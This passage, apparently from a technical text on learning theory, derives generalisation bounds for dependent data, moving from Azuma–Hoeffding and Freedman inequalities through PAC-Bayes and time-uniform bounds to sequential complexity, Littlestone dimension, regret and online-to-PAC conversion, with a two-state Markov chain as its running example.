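Once we know the first $t-1$ observations, $m_t$ is a number, and $D_t$ has mean zero and lies between $m_t-1$ and $m_t$. This interval moves with the past, but its length is always 1. Hoeffding's lemma uses only the mean and the length, so it applies to the conditional distribution of $D_t$:

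$$E\big[e^{\lambda D_t}\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2/8}.$$

Now let $S_t=D_1+\dots+D_t$. The i.i.d. proof split the moment generating function of $S_n$ into a product of $n$ separate means, which dependence rules out. But given the first $n-1$ observations, $S_{n-1}$ is a known number and only $D_n$ is still random. We can therefore average over $Z_n$ first and over the past afterwards:

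$$E\big[e^{\lambda S_n}\big]=E\Big[e^{\lambda S_{n-1}}\,E\big[e^{\lambda D_n}\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{n-1}\big]\Big]\le e^{\lambda^2/8}\,E\big[e^{\lambda S_{n-1}}\big].$$

The same step removes $D_{n-1}$, then $D_{n-2}$, and so on. After $n$ steps we have $E[e^{\lambda S_n}]\le e^{n\lambda^2/8}$, which is the i.i.d. value. Markov's inequality with $\lambda=4\varepsilon$ then gives

$$P\big(R_{\text{seen}}(h)-\hat R(h)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

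This is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a direct extension of Hoeffding's inequality to martingales.

The union bound with prior weights $P(h)$ works as before. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

$$R_{\text{seen}}(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac1{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

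Lotfi and colleagues prove the bound in this form for language models. They also let the range of the loss vary from step to step, and the root mean square of the ranges then multiplies the square-root term.

The constant requires letting the interval for $D_t$ depend on the past, as *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) does in its version of the inequality. Many proofs, including the one in *A Simpler Proof of Kakutani's Conjecture on Random Subdivision and Its Generalizations* (2025), use only the weaker fact that $|D_t|\le1$. Each step then contributes $e^{\lambda^2/2}$ instead of $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, and the margin doubles.

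The bound holds for the file with 100 copies of each example, but it applies to $R_{\text{seen}}$, not to the marginal risk, for which the i.i.d. formula with $n=10{,}000$ failed. Suppose that the copies directly follow each original. The past then determines each copy, so the copy's loss equals its conditional expectation and $D_t=0$. Only the 100 originals contribute to the gap. The luckiest of the 1,000 predictors had a training error 0.16 below its marginal risk, but the gap between its training error and $R_{\text{seen}}$ is only 0.0016, well within the bound.

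### The two-state chain

The rule "predict no change" forecasts that the next state will equal the present one, so it is wrong exactly when the chain changes state. This happens with probability 0.05 at every step, after any history, so the rule's conditional risk is always 0.05 and $R_{\text{seen}}=0.05$.

A run of 10,001 observations gives 10,000 losses. If the rule is one of 1,000 predictors with equal weights and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.022, the same as for 10,000 independent examples. If the chain changes state 500 times, the rule has a training error of 5%, and the bound on its conditional risk is 7.2%. The margin does not depend on how the chain behaves, so it would be the same if the probability of a change were 0.0005, which would make mixing very slow, or if that probability drifted during the sequence, which would make the process non-stationary.

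### Predictors chosen after seeing the data

The proof requires $D_t$ to have mean zero given the past, which holds only if the observation $Z_t$ had no influence on the choice of $h$. This condition fails for a lookup table that stores the whole training sequence and, at step $t$, outputs the state that occurred at step $t$. The table's training error is zero. If we redraw each observation given the actual past, the table is wrong with probability 0.05 at the 9,500 steps where the chain stayed put and with probability 0.95 at the 500 steps where it changed, so its conditional risk on seen contexts is 0.095. The gap between this risk and the training error exceeds 0.012, the margin for a single predictor fixed in advance, so that margin can't be used for the table.

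The prior makes the bound valid for the table. Weighting all $2^{10{,}000}$ possible tables equally gives each a margin of 0.59, which is vacuous. A better prior weights each table by the probability that a chain with a 5% chance of change would produce it. A table with 500 changes then has $\log1/P(h)\approx1{,}986$ and a margin of about 0.32. This is more than three times the true gap, but it is a correct guarantee for a predictor that memorised everything.

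A predictor may change during the sequence without widening the bound, provided that the version used at step $t$ depends only on earlier observations. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) allows loss functions to vary in this way. A forecaster who updates a model every evening and scores it on the next day's weather can apply the single-predictor margin to the average of those scores. The guarantee covers the sequence of models, not the final one.

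### Freedman's inequality

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality uses only the range of the loss, so it allows for a variance of 0.25 at every step. The loss of the no-change rule has a conditional variance of only 0.0475. Freedman's inequality, from 1975, replaces the range with the sum of the conditional variances,

$$W_n=\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t^2,\qquad \sigma_t^2=E\big[D_t^2\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\big].$$

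The proof, as *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) sets it out, expands $e^{\lambda D_t}$ as a power series. The linear term vanishes on average because $D_t$ has mean zero given the past. If $|D_t|\le b$, each higher term is at most a multiple of $\sigma_t^2$, and adding them up gives, for $0\le\lambda<3/b$,

$$E\big[e^{\lambda D_t}\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\big]\le e^{g(\lambda)\sigma_t^2},\qquad g(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda^2}{2(1-\lambda b/3)}.$$

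The variance $\sigma_t^2$ can depend on the past, so we cannot pull it out of the expectation as a constant. We subtract it inside the exponent instead. Peeling off one step at a time then shows that $e^{\lambda S_n-g(\lambda)W_n}$ has a mean of at most 1, and Markov's inequality with the best $\lambda$ yields

$$P\big(S_n\ge a\ \text{ and }\ W_n\le v\big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{a^2}{2(v+ba/3)}\Big).$$

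Write $L=\log1/P(h)+\log1/\delta$, which is 9.9 in the running example. If $v$ is a known upper limit on $W_n$, the margin is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2vL}}{n}+\frac{2bL}{3n}.$$

For the no-change rule, $v=475$ and we can take $b=1$. The margin is $0.0097+0.0007=0.0104$, less than half the 0.022 from Azuma–Hoeffding. If the chain changed state with probability 0.005, the margin would be 0.0038, and with probability 0.0005 it would be 0.0017. As the variance goes to zero, only the term $2bL/(3n)$ remains, so the margin shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. For losses that behave like fair coin tosses, Freedman's inequality gives 0.0229, slightly worse than Azuma–Hoeffding.

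A learner who does not know the process does not know its conditional variances either. Chugg and colleagues include a bound that avoids them by using the squares of the observed losses. For the zero-one loss, the idea takes two lines. If the conditional risk at some step is $p$, then for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$E\big[e^{\lambda p}(1-\lambda)^{\ell}\mid\text{past}\big]=e^{\lambda p}(1-\lambda p)\le1.$$

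Multiplying these factors over all steps, peeling and applying the union bound gives

$$R_{\text{seen}}(h)\le\frac{\log\frac1{1-\lambda}}{\lambda}\,\hat R(h)+\frac{L}{\lambda n}.$$

Everything on the right is observable. With a training error of 5% and $\lambda=0.18$, the risk is at most 0.0606, a margin of 0.0106. Not knowing the variance therefore barely increases the margin here. We have to choose $\lambda$ before seeing the data, but a rough guess is enough, since any value from 0.1 to 0.3 keeps the margin below 0.013.

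Other empirical versions differ in their constants. The version in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) has a very short proof, but it gives a margin of 0.028 for the no-change rule and beats Azuma–Hoeffding only when the training error is below about 3%. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives explicit intervals for the average conditional mean of bounded observations, which for a fixed predictor's losses is $R_{\text{seen}}$. The intervals adapt to the variance and allow the conditional mean to drift. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) develops a fully empirical Freedman-type inequality for language models.

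### PAC-Bayes bounds for martingales

The union bound assigns a positive weight to each predictor, which is impossible if a parameter can take any real value. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this problem by bounding an average over predictors. The learner starts with a prior distribution $\pi$ over the class. After seeing the data, it produces another distribution $\rho$, called the posterior, which need not come from Bayes' rule. To make a prediction, the learner draws a predictor at random from $\rho$.

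The complexity term is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=E_{h\sim\rho}\Big[\log\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}\Big].$$

It is zero if the two distributions are equal, and it equals $\log1/\pi(h)$, the complexity term of the union bound, if $\rho$ puts all its weight on one member $h$ of a countable class.

In place of the union bound, the proof uses the change-of-measure inequality, which holds for any function $\phi$ and every posterior at once:

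$$E_\rho[\phi(h)]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\log E_\pi\big[e^{\phi(h)}\big].$$

Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, combined it with the martingale argument. Let $\phi(h)=\lambda S_n(h)-n\lambda^2/8$. For each predictor, peeling shows that $e^{\phi(h)}$ has a mean of at most 1 over the data. Because the prior does not depend on the data, the average $E_\pi[e^{\phi(h)}]$ also has a mean of at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it stays below $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Hence, for all posteriors simultaneously,

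$$E_\rho[R_{\text{seen}}(h)]\le E_\rho[\hat R(h)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\log\frac1\delta}{\lambda n}+\frac\lambda8.$$

The best $\lambda$ turns the last two terms into $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\log(1/\delta))/(2n)}$, the familiar form. But the best $\lambda$ depends on the posterior, and hence on the data, so Seldin and colleagues prove the bound for a grid of values, each $c$ times the one before, and use the one nearest the best $\lambda$. This multiplies the margin by $(1+c)/2$ and adds a small term to the divergence.

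Suppose a class has ten parameters between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, and the learner returns a uniform distribution over a box with sides of 0.01. The divergence is $10\log100\approx46$. With 10,000 steps and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.050, ignoring the small amount the grid adds. Narrower boxes allow a closer fit to the data but increase the divergence. Sides of 0.001 would raise the margin only to 0.060.

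Seldin and colleagues also give a version with conditional variances, which extends Freedman's gain to averages over predictors. A third version is tighter than Azuma–Hoeffding when the training error is near 0 or 1, but it assumes that each predictor's conditional risk is the same at every step. The no-change rule meets this condition, but the predictor "always state 0" does not, because its conditional risk jumps between 0.05 and 0.95.

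Balsubramani (2026), in *Information on trajectories*, calculates exactly how much such proofs lose. The change-of-measure step loses the divergence between $\rho$ and the posterior that weights each predictor by $\pi(h)e^{\phi(h)}$, so a learner who uses that posterior loses nothing at this step. For Azuma–Hoeffding, part of the loss comes from replacing the true moment generating function with Hoeffding's upper bound. On the no-change rule, this bound allows for about five times the actual variance, and Freedman's inequality recovers this part of the loss.

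### Bounds that hold at every sample size

All these bounds assume a sample size $n$ fixed in advance. In practice, people often watch the results come in and stop when they look good. A bound that fails with probability 5% at each sample size may fail much more often at a sample size chosen this way.

The martingale proof needs only one change to cover this case. For a fixed predictor, consider the process

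$$N_t=e^{\lambda S_t-t\lambda^2/8},\qquad N_0=1.$$

The peeling step shows that the expected value of $N_t$ given the past is at most $N_{t-1}$, which makes the process a supermartingale. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that $N_n$ reaches $1/\delta$ at one chosen time $n$ by $\delta$. Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the same bound on the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 *ever* reaches $1/\delta$. Averaging these processes over the prior gives another supermartingale, so the change-of-measure argument still works.

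Chugg and colleagues use this to turn many PAC-Bayes bounds into time-uniform ones, which hold for all sample sizes at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $t$ and every posterior,

$$E_\rho[R_{\text{seen}}(h)]\le E_\rho[\hat R(h)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\log\frac1\delta}{\lambda t}+\frac\lambda8,$$

where both risks are averages over the first $t$ steps. At $t=n$ this is exactly the fixed-time bound, so validity at all other times comes free. The bound therefore holds at every stopping time, meaning any time that a rule picks using only the data so far.

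It holds even for a time picked in hindsight, because it covers the whole path. Arguments that control only the expected value of $N_t$ do not extend to such times. In Balsubramani's example, a similar process starts at 1 and has mean 1 at every fixed time, but its expected value at the time of its maximum exceeds 20 within 197 steps.

The drawback is that a single $\lambda$ suits only one sample size. The term $\lambda/8$ never shrinks, so the margin levels off as the data grow. Chugg and colleagues solve this by averaging the supermartingale over a normal distribution of $\lambda$ with mean 0 and variance $\beta$. For losses between 0 and 1, the calculation gives the margin

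$$\frac1t\sqrt{\frac{s_t}{\beta}\Big(2\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+2\log\frac1\delta+\log s_t\Big)},\qquad s_t=1+\frac{\beta t}4.$$

The printed formula lacks the two factors of 2 and is false. For a single predictor with fair-coin losses, 10,000 steps, $\beta\approx4$ and $\delta=10^{-10}$, the gap exceeds the printed margin with probability about $7\times10^{-9}$, roughly seventy times the formula's limit of $\delta$.

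The table compares the margins for one of 1,000 equally weighted predictors with $\delta=0.05$, when we tune both time-uniform bounds to 10,000 steps.

| Steps | Fixed-time bound for that number of steps | Time-uniform, single $\lambda=0.089$ | Time-uniform, averaged over $\lambda$ with $\beta=0.0088$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 40,000 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
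| 1,000,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0112 | 0.0026 |

Averaging makes the bound about 10% looser at 10,000 steps and less than 20% looser at a million, which is a small increase given that it allows stopping at any time.

In *PAC-Bayes with Unbounded Losses through Supermartingales*, Haddouche and Guedj (2022) independently derived time-uniform bounds and extended them to losses with no upper limit, such as the squared error. Chugg and colleagues show that such bounds need only a finite expected squared loss given the past. They warn, however, that badly behaved data or losses can make the bounds meaningless, even though the theorems make no explicit assumption about the data.

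### Classes too large for a prior

The martingale argument applies to one predictor at a time. Extending it to a whole class requires either a union bound or a PAC-Bayes bound, which uses a prior and a posterior. When parameters are real numbers, any single predictor typically has prior probability zero, so its complexity term in the union bound is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds stay finite, but they apply to a predictor drawn at random from the posterior, not to the one that training produced.

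Rounding the parameters makes the class finite, but the complexity term grows with the number of parameters. Each 32-bit parameter adds $32\log2\approx22$ to it. With 10,000 steps and zero-one loss, about 225 such parameters bring the margin to 0.5, so even with zero training error the bound is no better than a random guess between two states. For independent data, Rademacher complexity avoids this growth when many predictors behave alike. But the proof of its bound swaps training examples with fresh ones, and in a dependent sequence a swap at one step changes the distribution of everything after it. Infinite classes therefore need a measure of complexity that allows for every way the sequence might have continued, which the third view supplies.

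## Third view: assume nothing about how the data arise

The martingale bounds assume nothing about the process, but they need prior weights on the predictors. The third view also assumes nothing about the process, and it handles infinite classes directly. Its bounds must hold for every data-generating process, including one that reacts to the past in the worst way for the learner. Some very simple classes have no such bound.

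### Thresholds and a sequence that reacts

A threshold classifier $h_\theta$ takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $x\ge\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The first input is $1/2$, and a fair coin toss decides its label. A label of 1 fits the thresholds up to $1/2$, and a label of 0 fits those above $1/2$. Each later input is the midpoint of the interval of thresholds that fit all labels so far, and a new toss decides its label. Each label halves this interval, so after $n$ steps its length is $2^{-n}$, and every threshold in it has zero training error.

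The labels are coin tosses, however, so every threshold has a 0.5 chance of being wrong at each step, regardless of what came before. The conditional risk on seen contexts is 0.5 for every threshold in the class, and the gap for the best-fitting threshold is 0.5 however long the sequence is.

Rakhlin and Sridharan, in *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*, give a version without labels, in which the inputs themselves are random. The expected value of the largest gap is then $1/4$ for every $n$. (The chapter gives $1/2$, but a step can add at most $1/2$ to the sum, and on average only half of the steps add anything.)

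With independent inputs, thresholds are among the easiest classes to learn. The VC dimension of a class (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible combination. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold gives the smaller of two inputs the label 1 and the larger one the label 0. A finite VC dimension is enough for i.i.d. learning. On 10,000 independent inputs with coin-toss labels, the threshold with the lowest training error has a training error of about 0.492, which is 0.008 below its true error of 0.5.

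The example does not contradict the bound for finite classes. The first $n$ steps require only $2^n$ different thresholds, each $n$ bits long, so the complexity term is $n\log2$ and the margin is about $\sqrt{(\log2)/2}\approx0.59$ for every large $n$. This exceeds the true gap of 0.5, so the bound holds, but it is vacuous. With 32-bit thresholds, the sequence can halve the interval only 32 times, and the margin for 10,000 steps is 0.036.

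### The tangent sequence and the tree

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality works on this sequence for a fixed threshold. The largest gap in the class is harder to bound, because the swapping proof behind Rademacher complexity fails when the data are dependent. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2013), in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, found a version that works for dependent data.

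It starts with the shadow sequence of second draws described earlier, also called the tangent sequence $Z'_1,\dots,Z'_n$. The average expected loss on these draws is $R_{\text{seen}}(h)$. Since the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages,

$$E\sup_h\big(R_{\text{seen}}(h)-\hat R(h)\big)\le E\sup_h\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(\ell(h,Z'_t)-\ell(h,Z_t)\big).$$

With independent data, exchanging $Z_t$ and $Z'_t$ leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so we can multiply each difference by a random sign. In a dependent sequence, the exchange can change the joint distribution, because the later observations were drawn conditional on $Z_t$ rather than $Z'_t$.

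Rakhlin and colleagues therefore start with the last step, $n$. Exchanging $Z_n$ and $Z'_n$ affects no later step, so they can give the last difference a random sign $\varepsilon_n$. They then replace $Z_n$ and $Z'_n$ with whichever fixed pair of examples makes the expression largest. This can only raise the bound, and afterwards the last step no longer depends on the process. The same argument then applies to step $n-1$, and repeating it back to the first step removes all dependence on the process.

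What remains is a sequence of fair coin tosses $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and a choice of examples in which the example at step $t$ may depend on the tosses before it. A binary tree records such a choice. The root holds the first example, its two children hold the examples to use after $\varepsilon_1=-1$ and $\varepsilon_1=+1$, and so on. Write $z_t(\varepsilon)$ for the example that the tosses lead to at step $t$. The sequential Rademacher complexity is

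$$\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n=\sup_{z}\;E_\varepsilon\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\varepsilon_t\,\ell\big(h,z_t(\varepsilon)\big)\Big],$$

where the first supremum is over all trees of depth $n$. For every process,

$$E\sup_h\big(R_{\text{seen}}(h)-\hat R(h)\big)\le2\,\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n.$$

In a tree, each example can depend on the random signs drawn before it. If all nodes at the same depth hold the same example, the tree is a list of $n$ examples, and the expression reduces to ordinary Rademacher complexity (apart from a factor of 2 and an absolute value in the earlier definition).

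For thresholds, that ability keeps the complexity at $1/2$ for every $n$, which is the largest value possible for losses between 0 and 1. The tree that achieves this has the input $1/2$ at the root, $1/4$ and $3/4$ below it, and so on, as in a binary search. Along every path, some threshold has a loss of 1 exactly where the sign is $+1$. On a fixed list of 10,000 distinct inputs, with all labels equal, the complexity is about 0.008.

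Rakhlin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any class, there is a process whose expected largest gap is at least about $\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n/2$, up to a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. Apart from that term, a different complexity measure could therefore improve the worst-case bound by a factor of at most about four.

Together, the two bounds give a uniform martingale law of large numbers. The largest gap in the class, in either direction, tends to zero uniformly over all processes if and only if $\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n$ tends to zero.

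### Littlestone dimension

For a finite class of $N$ predictors with losses between 0 and 1, the sequential complexity is at most $\sqrt{(\log N)/(2n)}$. The expected largest gap is at most twice this bound, which is 0.037 for 1,000 predictors and 10,000 steps. A direct argument without the tree gives 0.019, so symmetrisation doubles the bound.

For an infinite class, we need a way to count only the predictors that matter. Counting the different patterns of losses over the whole tree can give a huge number even for a simple class, because a tree of depth $n$ has $2^n-1$ nodes. Rakhlin and colleagues reduce the count by letting different patterns represent the same predictor on different paths. Suppose a class has one predictor for each of the $2^{n-1}$ nodes in the last row, with a loss of 1 at that node and 0 everywhere else. On any single path, a predictor's losses are either all zero or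 zero until a final 1, so two patterns are enough and the complexity term is $\log2$ instead of $(n-1)\log2$.

The number of patterns needed depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is the depth of the largest tree of inputs on which the class can produce every sequence of labels. Each input in the tree may depend on the labels so far. Nick Littlestone introduced the dimension in 1988 for a prediction game in which some predictor in the class is always right. He showed that an opponent can force any learner to make as many mistakes as the dimension, and gave a method that never makes more. The VC dimension has the same definition, except that the inputs must be fixed in advance, so it is never larger than the Littlestone dimension.

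If the Littlestone dimension is $d$, the number of patterns needed for the zero-one loss is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom ni,$$

which grows like a power of $n$ instead of exponentially. For $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, its logarithm is about 77, and the expected largest gap is at most 0.12. If the dimension is infinite, the complexity does not tend to zero. For classifiers with the zero-one loss, a bound that holds for every process therefore exists exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite.

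This is a severe restriction. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) calls the classes that satisfy it "somewhat contrived". One of its examples is the set of classifiers that output 1 on at most $k$ inputs, which has dimension $k$. Thresholds have infinite dimension, and so do linear classifiers on ordinary continuous inputs, because they include thresholds.

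### Which classes keep the i.i.d. rate

Linear predictors with real-valued outputs do much better. Suppose that the weight vector has length at most $B$, the inputs have length at most $X$, and we measure the complexity of the outputs themselves. The best weight vector points in the direction of the signed sum of the inputs, so the complexity on a tree is

$$\frac Bn\,E\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^n\varepsilon_t\,x_t(\varepsilon)\Big\|\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^nE\|x_t(\varepsilon)\|^2}\le\frac{BX}{\sqrt n}.$$

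Squaring the sum produces cross terms $\varepsilon_s\varepsilon_t\,x_s\cdot x_t$. For $s<t$, the toss $\varepsilon_t$ is independent of everything else in the product, so each cross term averages to zero even though $x_t$ depends on earlier tosses. The result is the same as for independent data.

An adversary exploits the jump in a threshold. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, show that replacing the jump with a ramp of finite slope makes the class learnable against any sequence. The class of all bounded functions on an interval whose slope stays below a fixed limit is also learnable in this sense. For any chosen accuracy, a finite list of functions can approximate every member of such a class at all inputs at once, so it doesn't matter how the inputs arise. No finite list does this for thresholds, because any two thresholds disagree completely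 on the inputs between them.

Neural networks with bounded weights and smooth activation functions are also learnable, but the bound multiplies a large factor for every layer. The factor comes from a step that passes from the complexity of one function class to that of the class after a transformation, such as a loss. For a transformation with slope at most 1, it is

$$8\big(1+4\sqrt2\,\log^{3/2}(en^2)\big),$$

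which is about 3,900 for $n=10{,}000$. The i.i.d. version of this step has no logarithmic factor, and Rakhlin and colleagues leave open whether one can remove it here. High-probability versions have large constants too. For 1,000 predictors and 10,000 steps, the one in the 2013 paper gives a margin of 0.39, against 0.022 from the union bound. The theory is therefore much better at telling which classes have a worst-case bound than at supplying numbers.

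### Regret

Online learning is a way to study prediction without any probabilities. At each step, a learner chooses a predictor, sees the next example and suffers the loss. Its regret after $n$ steps is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_n=\sum_{t=1}^n\ell(h_t,z_t)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{t=1}^n\ell(h,z_t).$$

A standard method for a finite class is exponential weights, which draws $h_t$ at random, giving each predictor a weight that falls exponentially with its past loss. For $N$ predictors and losses between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most $\sqrt{(n\log N)/2}$ on any sequence. With 1,000 predictors and 10,000 steps, the bound is 186 more errors than the best predictor makes, or 0.019 per step.

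Regret and the generalisation gap are closely related. By a minimax theorem, the best guarantee against an adversary who picks the examples equals the regret in a game where the adversary must announce the distribution of each example before the learner moves. In that game, the learner can choose the predictor with the lowest expected loss at that step. Its expected loss is then no higher than that of any fixed $h$, so its regret per step is on average at most

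$$E\sup_h\big(R_{\text{seen}}(h)-\hat R(h)\big).$$

The expected largest gap is at most $2\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n$. For predictions scored by absolute error, the best achievable regret per step is between one and two times the sequential complexity of the predictors, as *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) also reports.

The argument proves that a good learner exists without constructing one. For classifiers with Littlestone dimension $d$, it gives a total regret between constant multiples of $\sqrt{nd}$ and $\sqrt{nd\log n}$ when $n\ge d$. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz first derived these rates in 2009 from an explicit algorithm. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) addresses the gap between the two bounds. *On Equivalence of Martingale Tail Bounds and Deterministic Regret Inequalities* (Rakhlin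 and Sridharan, 2015) extends the link to high-probability statements, so that a regret bound for an algorithm can be used to prove a tail bound for martingales.

### From regret to a generalisation bound

Regret compares losses on the observed sequence only. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile showed in 2004 how to turn it into a guarantee about new data, a method known as online-to-batch conversion. Suppose that the examples are i.i.d. and an online learner reads them once, in order. It chooses $h_t$ before seeing $Z_t$, so $R(h_t)-\ell(h_t,Z_t)$ is a martingale difference. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

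$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nR(h_t)\le\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\hat R(h)+\frac{\text{Regret}_n}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The size of the class affects the bound only through the regret. To get a single predictor, one can pick one of the $h_t$ at random or, if the loss is convex, average their outputs. For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound for exponential weights is about $0.019+0.012=0.031$ above the lowest training error.

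With dependent data, the same proof covers how each $h_t$ performs at its own step, but not how it performs later. Agarwal and Duchi addressed this in 2012 for mixing processes, in which the distant future is nearly independent of the past. They score $h_t$ on an example some steps ahead, where its expected loss is close to the marginal risk. To relate that score to the regret, they assume that the learner is stable, meaning that its predictor changes little from step to step, and that the loss changes gradually with the predictor.

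Online-to-batch conversion covers only the predictors that an online learner produces. Most people train models in other ways, for example by going through the data many times. Lugosi and Neu (2023) removed this limitation with a method they call online-to-PAC conversion. They use a hypothetical online learner, which nobody has to run, to analyse an arbitrary training algorithm.

At each step, the imaginary learner chooses a distribution $P_t$ over predictors. It then pays the average, over $P_t$, of the cost

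$$c_t(h)=\ell(h,Z_t)-R_{\text{marg}}(h).$$

The real training algorithm returns a distribution $\rho$ after seeing all the data, as in PAC-Bayes bounds. Its generalisation gap is minus the average cost of $\rho$. Adding and subtracting the cost of the imaginary learner gives

$$E_\rho\big[R_{\text{marg}}(h)-\hat R(h)\big]=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(E_{P_t}[c_t]-E_\rho[c_t]\big)}_{\text{regret against }\rho,\text{ per step}}-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nE_{P_t}[c_t].$$

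The first part is a regret, which an online algorithm can keep small for any sequence of costs. If the data are i.i.d., the second part is a sum of martingale differences, because the learner chose $P_t$ before seeing $Z_t$. Taking exponential weights with learning rate $\eta$ and starting distribution $\pi$ as the imaginary learner gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E_\rho\big[R_{\text{marg}}(h)-\hat R(h)\big]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)}{\eta n}+\frac\eta2+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

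This is a PAC-Bayes bound with slightly worse constants. In the running example of 1,000 equally weighted predictors, the best $\eta$ gives a margin of 0.062 instead of 0.022. But any other online algorithm with a regret bound yields its own generalisation bound, and other measures of how far $\rho$ is from $\pi$ can replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Delayed feedback for mixing data

The regret part needs no assumption about the data, so dependence can harm only the second part. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, repair that part by making the imaginary learner wait. It must choose $P_t$ using only the examples up to step $t-d$. They assume that for every predictor and every past,

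$$R_{\text{marg}}(h)-E\big[\ell(h,Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-d}\big]\le\phi_d,$$

where $\phi_d$ falls as the delay $d$ grows. Given the examples up to step $t-d$, the distribution $P_t$ is fixed, so each term of the second part has an expected value of at most $\phi_d$.

Terms that are $d$ steps apart then behave like martingale differences plus a small bias. Splitting the sequence into $d$ interleaved subsequences and bounding each one gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

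$$E_\rho\big[R_{\text{marg}}(h)-\hat R(h)\big]\le\frac{\text{Regret}_{d,n}}{n}+\phi_d+\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The delay also raises the regret. A simple way to handle delayed feedback is to run $d$ copies of an ordinary online learner in rotation, each taking every $d$-th step, so that each copy plays $n/d$ rounds. If the ordinary regret grows like $\sqrt n$, the total is of order $d\sqrt{n/d}=\sqrt{dn}$, or $\sqrt{d/n}$ per step. Both terms therefore scale as if there were $n/d$ examples instead of $n$.

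If $\phi_d$ falls exponentially, like $Ce^{-d/\tau}$, a delay of about $\tau\log n$ makes it negligible, and the bound shrinks at the i.i.d. rate apart from a factor of about $\sqrt{\tau\log n}$. If $\phi_d$ falls like $d^{-r}$, the best delay grows like $n^{1/(1+2r)}$ and the bound shrinks like $n^{-r/(1+2r)}$, which is $n^{-4/9}$ for $r=4$. If $\beta$ also falls like $d^{-4}$, a fixed failure probability allows the block method about $n^{4/5}$ blocks, so its bound can shrink like $n^{-2/5}$. That is faster than the $n^{-1/4}$ that Mohri and Rostamizadeh state, but slightly slower than the delayed bound. The block method subtracts a dependence term from the allowed failure probability for every block, whereas the delayed bound adds $\phi_d$ to the margin.

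On the two-state chain, with losses that depend on the current state, $\phi_d=0.9^d/2$ and $\tau\approx9.5$. For 10,000 steps, the recommended delay is 88 steps, which gives a margin of 0.58 for 1,000 predictors. A delay of 19 steps reduces the margin to 0.34, but this is about the same as with blocks of 100 steps, so the better rate brings no benefit at this sample size.

The assumption is weaker than the usual mixing conditions in that it concerns only the expected loss, so it can hold for a process that never mixes. One such process is the earlier example that halves a number and puts a new coin toss in front of its binary digits. If the loss is a function of that number with slope at most 1, then $\phi_d\le2^{-d}$. The assumption is also stronger, because the inequality must hold after every past, however rare. The Gaussian autoregressive process can therefore fail it, as it fails φ-mixing,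 despite being β-mixing. Abélès and colleagues describe their condition as a slight relaxation of β-mixing, which is right only if one defines β by the worst past.

They also cover predictors with memory, such as recurrent neural networks, whose loss depends on the whole history, provided the influence of old inputs gradually fades. If inputs more than $d$ steps old can change the loss by at most $B_d$, then the mixing term is evaluated at a gap of $d/2$ and $2B_{d/2}$ is added to it.

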